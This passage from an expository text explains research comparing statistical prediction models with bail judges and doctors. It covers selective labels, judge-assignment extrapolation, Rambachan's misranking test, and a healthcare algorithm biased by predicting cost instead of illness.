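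Judge assignment gives some indication of how large the bias is. If judges jail the riskier of two people with the same record, then defendants released by strict judges, who jail more people, should be safer than defendants with the same records released by lenient judges. Kleinberg and colleagues say that their evidence from judge assignment, along with other checks, suggests that the bias is small. They also repeated the simulation under what they describe as fairly extreme assumptions about unobserved risk and got qualitatively similar results.

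Logistic regression, a decades-old standard statistical technique, also beat the judges, so the gain depends only partly on the choice of method. The machine-learning model's gain was 25% larger than logistic regression's, and most of its advantage in accuracy was at the extremes of the risk ranking.

### A model of the judges

Judges see things that aren't in the data, such as how defendants behave in court and what they wear. Economists usually expect extra information to improve a decision, or at least not to make it worse. The researchers tested this by training a second model on the same inputs as the first, but to predict the judge's decision instead of the defendant's behaviour.

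Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and judges release 80 of them. This second model, the "predicted judge", gives each of the 100 an 80% chance of release. It can't distinguish the 20 the judges jailed, because whatever set them apart isn't in the data. If the judges were responding to useful private information, those 20 were riskier, and the real judges should do better than a rule that treats all 100 alike. If they were responding to mood or to a defendant's clothes, the rule should do better because it ignores those things.

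The researchers ranked defendants by the predicted probability that a judge would release them, then released them in that order. This rule beat the real judges by a wide margin, even though it was trained only on the judges' own decisions, with no data on whether defendants came back to court. Psychologists have called this effect judgmental bootstrapping since the 1970s. The researchers conclude that the unrecorded factors in the judges' decisions "create noise, not signal".

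That result is an average, so a judge may sometimes learn something important from a defendant's answers and still lose more through inconsistency on other days than the insight gains. Some of the noise may also come from disagreement between judges, because the model blends many judges into one. The rule would also free some people whom the judges jailed, so scoring it also depends on outcomes that nobody observed. The result is good evidence that judges' departures from their usual pattern don't help on the whole, but it doesn't identify which judges are making mistakes. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

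### Money bail, other crimes and race

The comparison also treats bail as a choice between release and jail, but many judges set a sum of money, and the defendant goes free if he can pay it. These judges have to predict both whether the defendant will come back and whether he can afford the amount, and some people are in jail because the second prediction was wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues combined the two into one outcome, released or not. They argue that this should put the model at a disadvantage, since it can only release or detain, while the judge has more options. They also report that handling money bail in other ways made little difference.

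A local non-profit also gave the judges a release recommendation based on six questions, including whether the defendant had a phone, a New York address and someone coming to court in support. The study therefore compares the model with judges who already had a simple statistical aid. If the recommendations helped them, judges without them would do worse.

A more serious objection is that a judge might knowingly accept more missed court dates in order to jail people who seem violent, even though New York law doesn't allow for this. The researchers found that the model's gains didn't come at the expense of public safety, because people who are likely to miss court are also more likely to commit other offences. In the Bureau of Justice Assistance's summary for policymakers, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), the ranking that cuts missed court dates by 24.7% also cuts other crime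 by 11.1%. When the researchers trained the model on violent crime instead, the simulated rate of murder, rape and robbery fell by 57.3% with no increase in jailing.

Judges or the public may also care about racial disparities. Of the defendants in the study, 48.8% were African-American and 33.3% were Hispanic. Although the model didn't use race, its inputs could be correlated with race, so a lower crime rate might have come with a larger share of minority defendants in jail. The researchers altered the release rule so that the share of Black and Hispanic people among those jailed was no higher than their share among all defendants. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the altered rule still cut missed court dates by 23.0%, compared with 24.7% before the change. Limiting this disparity therefore conflicted little with reducing missed court dates, though the comparison only covers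 who is jailed and doesn't test whether the risk scores are fair.

These checks work because a bail decision has few legitimate aims, and the data cover most of them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against applying the same reasoning to sentencing. A sentencing judge may consider deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the chance of a new offence. Even if a model predicted new offences better than the judge, that wouldn't show the judge's sentences were wrong, because the model would leave out those other aims.

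The researchers similarly complain that the older studies by Meehl and others, which compared experts with formulas, mostly ignored both selective labels and omitted payoffs. A study of hiring, for instance, might score predictions only for the people the firm hired. We then can't be sure how well either the experts or the formula would have done on all the applicants.

The re-ranking figures also assume that the court follows the ranking. In practice, a judge would see the prediction and then decide, as judges did in a later randomised trial in Wisconsin. The simulation estimates what better predictions could be worth, and the researchers say they are not proposing to let an algorithm decide.

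### The same test in forty counties

New York's rules and its checklist are unusual, so Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151,461 people arrested for felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. In most of these counties, judges had to consider the risk of new crimes as well as missed court dates, and the researchers trained a new model to predict either one.

Again, judges released many people who were predictably very risky. Releasing people by the model's ranking instead would have reduced crime, in this broader sense, by 18.8% at the judges' release rate, or jailed 24.5% fewer people with no increase in crime. Both gains are smaller than in New York, but they are in the same direction even though the courts and the outcome are different.

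An important weakness of this replication is that the researchers couldn't compare lenient judges with strict ones, as they did in the original. The national data don't identify which judge heard which case, as Kleinberg and colleagues explain in the published article, so the national figures rest entirely on imputed outcomes.

### Estimating what the detained would have done

Imputation assumes that jailed and released people with the same records are alike. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) use judge assignment to avoid that assumption. They also study New York City, and their outcome is pretrial misconduct, which can mean missing court or being arrested for a new crime.

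Their idea is easiest to see with three invented judges who receive cases at random, so that each sees the same mix of people:

| Judge's release rate | Misconduct among those released | Range for all defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14% | 9.8% to 39.8% |
| 80% | 16% | 12.8% to 32.8% |
| 90% | 18% | 16.2% to 26.2% |

The last column uses the formula from the beginning of this section. Since all three judges see the same population, the narrowest range applies to all of their cases. Random assignment reduces the uncertainty from 30 points to 10 without any assumption about how the judges think.

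Getting a single figure requires extrapolation. The misconduct rate among the released rises by 2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the release rate. If that pattern continues, a judge who released everyone would see a rate of 20%, and because no outcomes would be missing, that is the estimate for the whole population. By that estimate, 20 of every 100 people the middle judge sees would commit misconduct if released. The 80 people this judge releases account for $0.16\times80=12.8$ of them, leaving 7.2 among the 20 in jail, a rate of 36%. Imputing the jailed people's outcomes from those of the released would have given a rate closer to 16% if the records explained little of the judge's choices.

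Economists call this approach *identification at infinity*. It needs judges whose release rates vary enough, preferably including some who release almost everyone, so that the extrapolation is short. It doesn't need a theory of how judges decide. Many other studies based on judge assignment assume that a strict judge would jail everyone whom a lenient judge would jail. This approach doesn't need that assumption, which may well be false.

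Arnold and colleagues use the method to train a model as well as to estimate an average. This is possible because a linear model needs very little from the outcomes. If $X$ is the list of inputs and $Y^*$ is whether a person would commit misconduct if released, the coefficients that minimise the average squared error are

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}[XX^{\top}]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[XY^*].$$

The first part involves only the inputs, which the court has for everybody. The second is a short list of averages, one for each input, and each can be extrapolated to a judge who releases everyone, just as the misconduct rate was. The squared error itself can be estimated in the same way. For an outcome coded 0 or 1 and a prediction $\hat Y=X^{\top}\beta$, it equals

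$$\mathbb{E}[Y^*]-2\beta^{\top}\mathbb{E}[XY^*]+\mathbb{E}[\hat Y^2],$$

which is the Brier score for all defendants, including those whose outcomes nobody saw.

They were mainly interested in racial discrimination, which they define as a difference in the average risk scores of Black and white defendants who have the same true potential for misconduct. They found that a conventional model, trained only on released defendants, gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher, a difference of about 8%. The gap came from the model's inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, which could happen if police and prosecutors had treated them more harshly in the past. A model that counts convictions as a sign of risk would then give Black defendants higher scores.

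The proposed remedy is to estimate this gap for each input and subtract it before fitting the model. That requires knowing each defendant's race, because the gap can't be located without it. It also requires the extrapolation, because the gap is defined among people with the same potential for misconduct, and the court never observes that potential in the people it detains.

The corrected model had no such gap in its scores, and its average squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. A fairness constraint usually makes a model less accurate, but here the correction for missing outcomes improved accuracy by more than the constraint reduced it, because the conventional model was trained on an unrepresentative group.

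The 12.1% estimate depends on the extrapolation. If misconduct rose faster among the people whom even lenient judges refuse to release, a straight line would put the overall rate too low, and this would introduce errors into both the model and its score. Arnold and colleagues tried other ways of extrapolating and got similar results. They suggest that the same approach could work for loans, medical diagnoses and foster care, where cases are often assigned to officials more or less by chance. The approach estimates averages for large groups, so it can't be used to determine whether any particular person in jail would have come back to court.

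## When does departing from a prediction show that the decision-maker was wrong?

Suppose a judge releases a man to whom a model gives a 60% chance of missing court, and jails a woman to whom it gives 15%. Three things could explain these decisions, and only the third is a prediction error. The judge's payoffs may differ between the two people, perhaps because the man would lose his job if jailed. The judge may have private information, such as a promise from the man's brother to drive him to court. Or the judge may be wrong about how risky the two people are.

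Rambachan (2024) worked out the conditions for distinguishing these explanations in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. In the New York bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the decisions of many judges and compared them with a model. Rambachan points out in a 2022 draft that this comparison can establish error only if payoffs are the same for every defendant and judge and private information doesn't vary between judges. His own method tests one judge at a time and needs none of these assumptions.

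### Why any pattern of choices can be defended

As with frost, a judge's threshold depends on how bad it is to release someone who then misses court, compared with jailing someone who would have come back. A judge who thinks a needless detention is half as bad as a missed court date has a threshold of one third.

Rambachan assumes that judges' beliefs are accurate on average, meaning that a judge's estimates for people with the same record average out to the true rate at which such people would miss court. The judge may also have any amount of private information about each person. Rambachan says that a judge makes *systematic prediction mistakes* if no combination of permitted payoffs and private information could make the judge's choices the best ones, given accurate beliefs.

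Without further assumptions, it is nearly always possible to defend a judge's decisions. One defense is that payoffs depend on everything in the record. The judge then has a separate threshold for each kind of defendant, so comparing a 20-year-old charged with theft to a 40-year-old charged with assault can't reveal an error. This defense is possible as long as the jailed people in each group could have been at least as risky as the released people in the same group.

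The judge could have another excuse even if the threshold is the same for everyone. Nobody knows whether the jailed people would have missed court, so perhaps all of them would have and the judge could tell. In that case all the detentions were correct, however harmless the records looked, and a high enough threshold would justify the releases too.

To show that a judge made a mistake, a researcher has to rule out two other explanations. One is that the judge's payoffs differed between defendants, and the other is that the jailed people were riskier than their recorded traits suggest. Ruling out the first requires an exclusion restriction, which here means assuming that some recorded traits affect the judge's estimate of the risk but not the payoffs. Ruling out the second requires a limit on how risky the jailed people could have been.

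### The misranking test

Suppose the people in group A have missed court before and the people in group B haven't. We assume that this difference affects the risk of missing court but not how bad it is to jail someone or to have them miss court. A judge released some people in group A, and 50% of them missed court. The same judge jailed some people in group B, at most 35% of whom would have missed court if released.

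If this judge was following a threshold $t$, everyone the judge released had a probability of at most $t$, given all that the judge knew. The average for the released people in group A must therefore be at most $t$, so $t$ is at least 50%. Everyone the judge jailed had a probability of at least $t$, so the average for the jailed people in group B must be at least $t$. That would make $t$ at most 35%, so no threshold fits both groups.

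Private information doesn't justify the judge's decisions, because the argument holds however the judge arrived at each person's probability, as long as the probabilities were right on average. If the judge had jailed 10 randomly chosen people from those released in group A and freed 10 randomly chosen people from those jailed in group B, 5 fewer people would have missed court in group A and at most 3.5 more in group B. Since fewer people would have missed court and the number in jail would have stayed the same, the judge would have preferred that result whatever the threshold was.

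The general test compares groups of people for whom the payoffs are the same. For all such groups $g$, it requires

$$\max_g\,(\text{miss rate of those released}) \;\le\; \min_g\,(\text{highest possible miss rate of those jailed}).$$

Rambachan proves that, for payoffs of the kind described above, some combination of a threshold and private information can explain all of the judge's choices if this condition holds, and none can if it fails. A judge who meets the condition may still have predicted badly.

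The 35% limit can come from the way courts assign judges. Suppose that two judges each see 100 people from group B, and that assignment is random, so the two sets of people are alike on average:

| | Released | Missed court | Jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge under test | 60 | 5 | 40 |
| A more lenient judge | 90 | 9 | 10 |

Even if all 10 people the lenient judge jailed would have missed court, the total for that judge's 100 people would be 19. The same limit applies to the other judge's 100 people. Five of the people that judge released missed court, so at most 14 of the 40 jailed would have, which is 35%. Without the lenient judge, the limit would be 100% and the test couldn't detect anything.

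Unlike Arnold and colleagues' extrapolation, this limit doesn't depend on a trend across judges continuing. It is therefore looser and will miss some mistakes that a correct extrapolation would reveal.

The exclusion restriction is harder to defend, because the test can only reject it together with the claim that the judge predicts accurately. If most people in group A were caring for small children, a judge might reasonably want a higher probability before jailing them, and the 50% and 35% would no longer conflict. Rambachan suggests basing the restriction on earlier research or on the legal rules about what judges may consider, or trying several restrictions and reporting how the answer changes.

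The law is an appealing standard for evaluating bail decisions, but a judge may depart from it either by misjudging the risk or by estimating the risk correctly and giving weight to something the law says to ignore. A better forecast would correct only the misjudged risk.

### Twenty-five New York judges

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in his New York sample. Together they handled 243,118 cases, and each handled at least 5,000. Even 5,000 cases are too few to compare every kind of defendant, because the recorded traits form 134,062 combinations. He therefore trained a model on people whom other judges had released, and used its predictions to sort each judge's defendants into ten groups by risk. He then compared the released people in the riskier half with the jailed people in the safer half, using judge assignment to bound how many of the jailed people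 would have missed court.

The model only sorts people into groups, and the comparison uses what happened in court, so the model's probabilities don't have to be right. A poor model would produce groups that resembled each other, and the test would then miss mistakes, but it wouldn't find mistakes that weren't there. This is an advantage over checking whether a judge agrees with a model, where any error in the model can look like an error by the judge.

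The draft reports the share of the 25 judges who failed under four assumptions about which traits might affect payoffs:

| Traits that may affect payoffs | Failed at the 5% level | Failed after correcting for 25 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction is needed because, with 25 tests at the 5% level, about one judge could fail by chance even if none of them made mistakes. It keeps the probability of even one false failure at or below 5%. In the published article, Rambachan reports the result as "at least 20%" of judges, or 5 of the 25. This figure is a minimum because the test only detects judges whose choices can't be explained by any of the permitted payoffs or by private information. It applies only to the busiest judges, and the other 240 in the sample may be better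 or worse.

The share of judges who failed the test rose from 24% to 32% when payoffs could depend on the charge as well as race. One would expect it to fall, because the added flexibility gives more ways to explain a judge's decisions. It probably rose because Rambachan sorted people by risk separately within each combination of race and charge, which changed the groups he was comparing. The difference is only two judges, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

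The draft also estimates how the judges' beliefs were wrong. Wherever the estimates were precise enough to tell, the judges *underreacted*, treating high-risk and low-risk people as more alike than they were. Suppose one group has an 80% chance of missing court and another has a 20% chance, but a judge acts as if the chances were 67% and 33%. The first group's true odds of missing court (4 to 1) are 16 times the second group's (1 to 4), but the judge acts as if they were only 4 times as high (2 to 1 versus 1 to 2).

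For every judge who failed Rambachan's test, the largest misranking involved people in the riskiest or safest fifth. This fits the New York bail study, in which judges released many people at the top of the risk ranking. Rambachan suggests that judges may not pay enough attention to the record, but his test doesn't identify the psychological cause.

### When replacing a judge helps

A judge who makes predictable mistakes might still do better overall than an algorithm. Rambachan simulated replacing judges with a rule that jails people when their predicted risk is above a threshold. He scored both on missed court dates and needless detentions, varying the relative weight of the two. Because some outcomes are missing, he compared the worst score each could get within the limits on those outcomes.

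For judges who failed the test, replacing all of their decisions improved this worst-case score under most weightings of the two errors. But when a needless detention was between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date, full replacement either didn't help or made the score worse. Those ratios correspond to thresholds between about 23% and 44%. In this range the algorithm released about as many people as the judges did, so correcting how the judges weighed the two errors could improve the score only a little, and the algorithm lacked whatever private information they had.

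Replacing the judges only for the riskiest and safest defendants worked better. It was never worse than the judges' decisions under any relative weighting of errors, and under some weightings it improved the worst-case score by 20%. The published article likewise concludes that using algorithms where judges make systematic mistakes "dominates the status quo". Fully replacing judges who passed the test lowered the worst-case score over a range of weightings.

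These comparisons are cautious because, when the algorithm would free people whom a judge jailed, the worst case assumes that those people were as risky as the limits allow. A lower worst-case score therefore means only that the algorithm might do worse in practice. The improvement from partial replacement is more convincing because it holds even under this assumption.

### Testing for heart attacks

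In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) study how doctors decide which emergency patients to test for a heart attack. They use a machine-learning model to estimate each patient's probability of a heart attack and look for cases where doctors' testing decisions depart from that estimate. They then use the patients' later health to judge whether the doctors were mistaken or knew something that wasn't in the model's data.

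They found mistakes in both directions. Doctors *overtest* by testing patients who are predictably at low risk and don't benefit. They also *undertest* by not testing some patients who are predictably at high risk and go on to suffer serious harm.

Payoffs could easily explain either finding alone. A doctor who fears being sued, or who works for a hospital that earns money from tests, may test people at very low risk. A doctor who worries about side effects may leave people at fairly high risk untested. But one threshold can't explain both. Suppose doctors test patients in one group and find a heart problem in 1% of them, while 10% of the untested patients in another group turn out to have one. The tests imply a threshold of 1% or less, and the decisions not to test imply a threshold of 10% or more. This is the same contradiction as in the example of the two groups of defendants.

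Why doctors test too much matters for policy. Paying less for tests would be a reasonable remedy if doctors tested too much only because tests were profitable. But if doctors also misjudge who is at risk, paying less could discourage tests for patients who need them as well as for those who don't.

Missing outcomes are a problem here too, though a less severe one than in bail. Doctors don't have test results for patients they didn't test, but medical records can show whether those patients later fell ill or died. If doctors had good reasons for not testing patients whom the model rated as high risk, those patients should have stayed well. Many didn't, which is evidence that doctors' private information doesn't fully explain their decisions. These records are an imperfect substitute for test results, since some untested patients may have had a blocked artery that caused no trouble during the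 study, and others may have fallen ill for a reason the test wouldn't have found.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also use a natural experiment. According to Rambachan, staffing constraints make doctors less likely on some days of the week to order a stress test, which checks how the heart responds to exertion. If patients who arrive on different days are otherwise alike, comparing their later health shows the effect of extra testing without relying on the doctors' choice of whom to test.

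The exclusion restriction is again the weak point. Rambachan notes that studies of medical testing usually assume that a doctor's payoffs are the same for all patients, so that a patient's traits affect only the estimated risk. That assumption may be wrong for a patient who is too frail for heart surgery. Such a patient could have a high risk of a heart attack but little to gain from a test, so skipping the test would be reasonable.

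### Judges who override an algorithm

Many courts now give judges an algorithm's recommendation, so researchers can study departures from a prediction more directly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of the recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

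A judge who overrides the algorithm may only have a different threshold for release. To rule out that explanation, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 84 of 100 people, but a stricter judge releases 80. If the judge follows the algorithm's ranking and jails the four riskiest of those 84, the judge's results will match those of an algorithm set to release 80. But if the judge releases a different 80 people and 14 of them commit misconduct (missing court or being arrested for a new crime), when only 12 of the algorithm's 80 would have, the judge's departures from the ranking increased misconduct.

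This judge would jail some of the 80 people the algorithm would release, so their outcomes are missing. The researchers estimate these outcomes by extrapolating across judges, as Arnold and colleagues did, but only among people with risk scores below a given cut-off. They repeat this for many cut-offs so they can compare every judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate.

On average, defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. The 2025 journal version by Angelova and colleagues gives the same 90% figure. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

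The figures depend heavily on the extrapolation. If the researchers had assumed only that the jailed people's misconduct rate was somewhere between 0 and 100%, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. They got similar results from several ways of extending the pattern, including one that extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and used limits for the remaining defendants. That makes the finding more credible, but it still requires some extrapolation.

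Comparing judges at the same release rate removes differences in overall leniency, but not differences in how judges value particular outcomes or people. As in New York, some judges may care more about violence than about missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with missed court dates alone, new arrests alone, violent arrests alone, and a measure weighted by the social cost of each kind of misconduct. They also repeated it separately for defendants of different races, ages, education levels and charges. The results were similar each time. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so even a judge with other aims would fall short of the legal standard.

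The recommendation itself may also change the consequences of certain decisions for the person making them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and says this fits that idea. For instance, a judge might find it safer to release someone if the algorithm also recommended it. A judge who overrides a recommendation could then be more convinced than one who decides without a recommendation, which makes the poor results of most overrides more striking.

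The 90% in this study and the 20% in Rambachan's measure different things. A judge with accurate beliefs, the algorithm's information and one threshold for everyone can't do worse on average than the algorithm at the same release rate. Doing worse therefore implies either a mistake or payoffs that vary between defendants. Angelova and colleagues mostly rule out varying payoffs, citing the law and their own checks. Rambachan allows payoffs to vary with race, age or the charge, and resolves every missing outcome in the judges' favor, which is why far fewer judges fail. The studies also cover different cities, and the judges in one of them had advice from a different algorithm.

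### What the better judges did differently

The judges who beat the algorithm were about as lenient as the others. They had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, at similar risk scores and for people with similar records. Angelova and colleagues conclude that these judges did better because of how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

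This city was an unusually good place to study private information. Judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The report included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warning from a court officer that the defendant might harm someone. The researchers had copies of the reports, so they could see most of what the judges saw.

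They trained a model to predict each group's release decisions using only the information available to the algorithm, like the "predicted judge" in the New York study. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the additional information they used must have helped them. The other judges did worse than the model of theirs. The additional information made their decisions less consistent without making them more accurate.

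The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the officers' warnings, which predicted a lot. They were also more likely to set money bail. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct rates. When surveyed about setting money bail, they put more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay.

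These findings suggest that training could help, for example by teaching judges to consider what a defendant can afford. But Angelova and colleagues describe the evidence on causes as suggestive, and comparing the two groups can't show that copying the better judges' habits would improve anyone's decisions. The researchers can estimate the share of judges who do better than the algorithm, but most individual judges have too few cases to tell reliably whether they belong to that group. A court therefore can't let only the best 10% override the algorithm and require everyone else to follow it.

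## Is the machine predicting what the decision needs?

The tests of judges and doctors described so far took the model's target as given. Most judges who overrode an algorithm had more missed court dates and arrests than the algorithm would have. That means they decided worse only if the court should care about those outcomes and jail is the right response to them. Accuracy on held-out data can't show whether either condition holds, because it measures how well a model predicts whatever its builders chose to record. A model can score well on the wrong target. It can also score well on an outcome that the decision itself changes, in which case a rising score may be a sign of harm.

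### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose candidates. Such software scores about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used model at a large academic hospital. Each year the model calculated a risk score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The hospital wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted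 the total cost of each patient's care in the coming year.

The researchers had scores, bills and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared the care costs and health of Black and white patients with the same score.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost of care, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
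| Chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same healthcare costs, so a check of calibration by race would have found little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, and worse kidney failure and anaemia. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 26% more chronic conditions.

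Both results can hold because Black patients' care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer patients' difficulty getting to a clinic or finding childcare, and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

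Predicting cost more accurately wouldn't have helped. Suppose, for simplicity, that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a white patient and $1,500 on a Black patient. If the model correctly forecasts $6,000 for both, the white patient has three conditions and the Black patient has four. A more accurate model of cost would reproduce that gap more closely.

To estimate how much the gap mattered, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The true gap may be larger, because a count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, and people who see doctors less often tend to get fewer diagnoses.

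### How the record exposed the fault

The researchers found the fault only when they compared people with equal scores, and they could explain it only because they knew the target. If the hospital had kept only a list of the people it enrolled, an outsider could easily have concluded that the programme favoured Black patients, who made up 19.2% of those enrolled and 11.9% of the whole sample.

The researchers could also use the recorded scores to examine the doctors' decisions separately. If the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores, at that band's actual rate, 18.3% of those enrolled would have been Black. The actual figure was 19.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Enrolling the people with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. So the doctors, who saw information from patients'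 records before deciding, corrected little of the model's error.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets, and tested them on a third of the patients that they had held out. For the 3% of patients with the highest scores, the results were:

| Target | Share of all costs that these patients generated | Black share of these patients |
|---|---|---|
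| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

A third target, the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, produced a share of Black patients between these two. All three models predicted one another's targets reasonably well, so comparing their accuracy would have done little to reveal that the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients at the top. The patients selected by the model trained on illness account for less of the spending, which is a loss only if the programme exists to find expensive patients rather than sick ones.

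The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they built a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. Chicago Booth reports that it reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while HealthExec and PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* give 84%. PBS also reports that the original model had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients. An 84% reduction would leave about 8,000 conditions unaccounted for.

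### Targets that nobody can record

That repair was possible because the hospital already had a better measure in its files. Liu and colleagues point out that the original choice was understandable, since hospitals collect much of their data to bill insurers and those data measure cost best. They distinguish targets that an organisation could measure with more effort, such as a detailed assessment of health, from those it can't observe at all.

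Crime belongs to the second kind. Courts want to know who will commit a crime if released, but models predict who will be arrested. If police catch 20% of offenders in one neighbourhood and 10% in another, equal numbers of offenders lead to twice as many arrests in the first. Collecting more court data wouldn't reveal the difference, because unrecorded crimes would still be missing. Liu and colleagues recommend checking whether a conclusion holds for several imperfect targets, and under different assumptions about how each relates to the outcome that matters.

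Medical outcomes can have the same problem. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites a model that Mullainathan and Obermeyer built to predict strokes among emergency patients. Four of its six most important variables measured how heavily people used health care, rather than biological signs of stroke. A stroke is recorded only if the patient comes to hospital and gets a diagnosis, so the model was partly predicting who does that.

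### Payoffs outside the target

A well-measured target may still cover only part of what the decision-maker wants. Economists call the rest *omitted payoffs*. Suppose a shop can hire one of two salespeople. The first would sell 100 items a month, and the second would sell 90 but also help colleagues sell another 20. A manager who hires the second gets the shop 110 sales instead of 100, but a researcher who counted only each person's own sales would record a prediction mistake.

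To fix this, the researcher has to add the missing effect to the payoffs. More accurate sales data wouldn't help, because the sales figures were right. Kleinberg and colleagues did something similar when they checked whether a bail policy aimed at missed court dates would also affect violent crime and racial disparities. Such checks can cover only the aims that someone has thought of and recorded.

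Some aims are hard to treat as outcomes. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in the United States, officials could have ranked people by their predicted risk of death. Instead, they used broad categories and put health workers near the front. Wang and colleagues say this was partly because health workers were at high risk and partly because people felt that health workers deserved it after months of dangerous work. The public could understand these categories and argue about them. Officials could in principle have added a numerical weight to a model for what people deserve, but they would still have needed public debate to decide how large it should be.

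Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to the joint-replacement study by Kleinberg and colleagues. Predicting death within a year leaves out surgical complications, recovery time and how much a patient values relief from pain. Some patients might want the operation even after seeing a bleak forecast.

### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

Suppose a clinic has enough of a treatment for only one of two patients. The treatment would lower patient A's risk of a heart attack from 60% to 55%, and patient B's from 30% to 10%. If the clinic ranks the patients by risk, it will treat A, but if it ranks them by benefit, it will treat B, whose risk would fall by 20 percentage points compared with A's 5.

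With 100 patients of each kind and 100 treatments, the expected results are:

| Who gets the treatment | Heart attacks among A patients | Heart attacks among B patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| A patients, ranked by risk | 55 | 30 | 85 |
| B patients, ranked by benefit | 60 | 10 | 70 |

The risk model in this example is perfectly accurate, so no test of its predictions would reveal the problem. To write the difference down, let $Y(0)$ be 1 if a patient would have a heart attack without treatment and 0 otherwise, and let $Y(1)$ be the same with treatment. For patients with data $x$,

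$$\text{risk}(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid x],\qquad \text{benefit}(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y(0)-Y(1)\mid x].$$

If treatment costs $C$ and a heart attack causes a loss of $L$, treating is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than $C/L$. The frost rule was correct to compare the risk itself with $C/L$ because protection always removed the whole risk. If $C/L$ is 0.1 here, only B should get the treatment, but someone who compared risk with 0.1 would treat both.

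The two rankings agree if benefit rises with risk. A drug that removed a quarter of everyone's risk would lower A's risk by 15 points and B's by 7.5. People who use risk scores often assume something like this without testing it. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume it when they give places in care programmes to the sickest people. Predicting illness instead of cost therefore corrected the measure of need, but didn't show that the neediest patients benefit most.

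The assumption is hard to test because nobody sees both $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ for the same person, so researchers can't check a forecast of benefit against a patient's outcome as they can a forecast of risk. They usually need an experiment that randomly chooses which of a set of similar patients get the treatment. Small benefits also take many patients to detect. For A's 5-point benefit to be even twice its standard error, a trial would need about 780 A patients in each group.

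The evidence from real programmes is mixed. Liu and colleagues describe an American scheme that scored people on unemployment benefits from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to keep claiming, and required those with high scores to attend job services. In 2003, Black and colleagues found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Officials in Cook County, Illinois, used risk scores to recommend supervised release, which there means electronic monitoring before trial. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision reduced missed court dates slightly more for riskier defendants, as the policy assumed. But the estimated effect was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic ones, so using one risk threshold for everyone placed some people under surveillance for little gain. Liu and colleagues consider these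 estimates too preliminary to support a specific policy.

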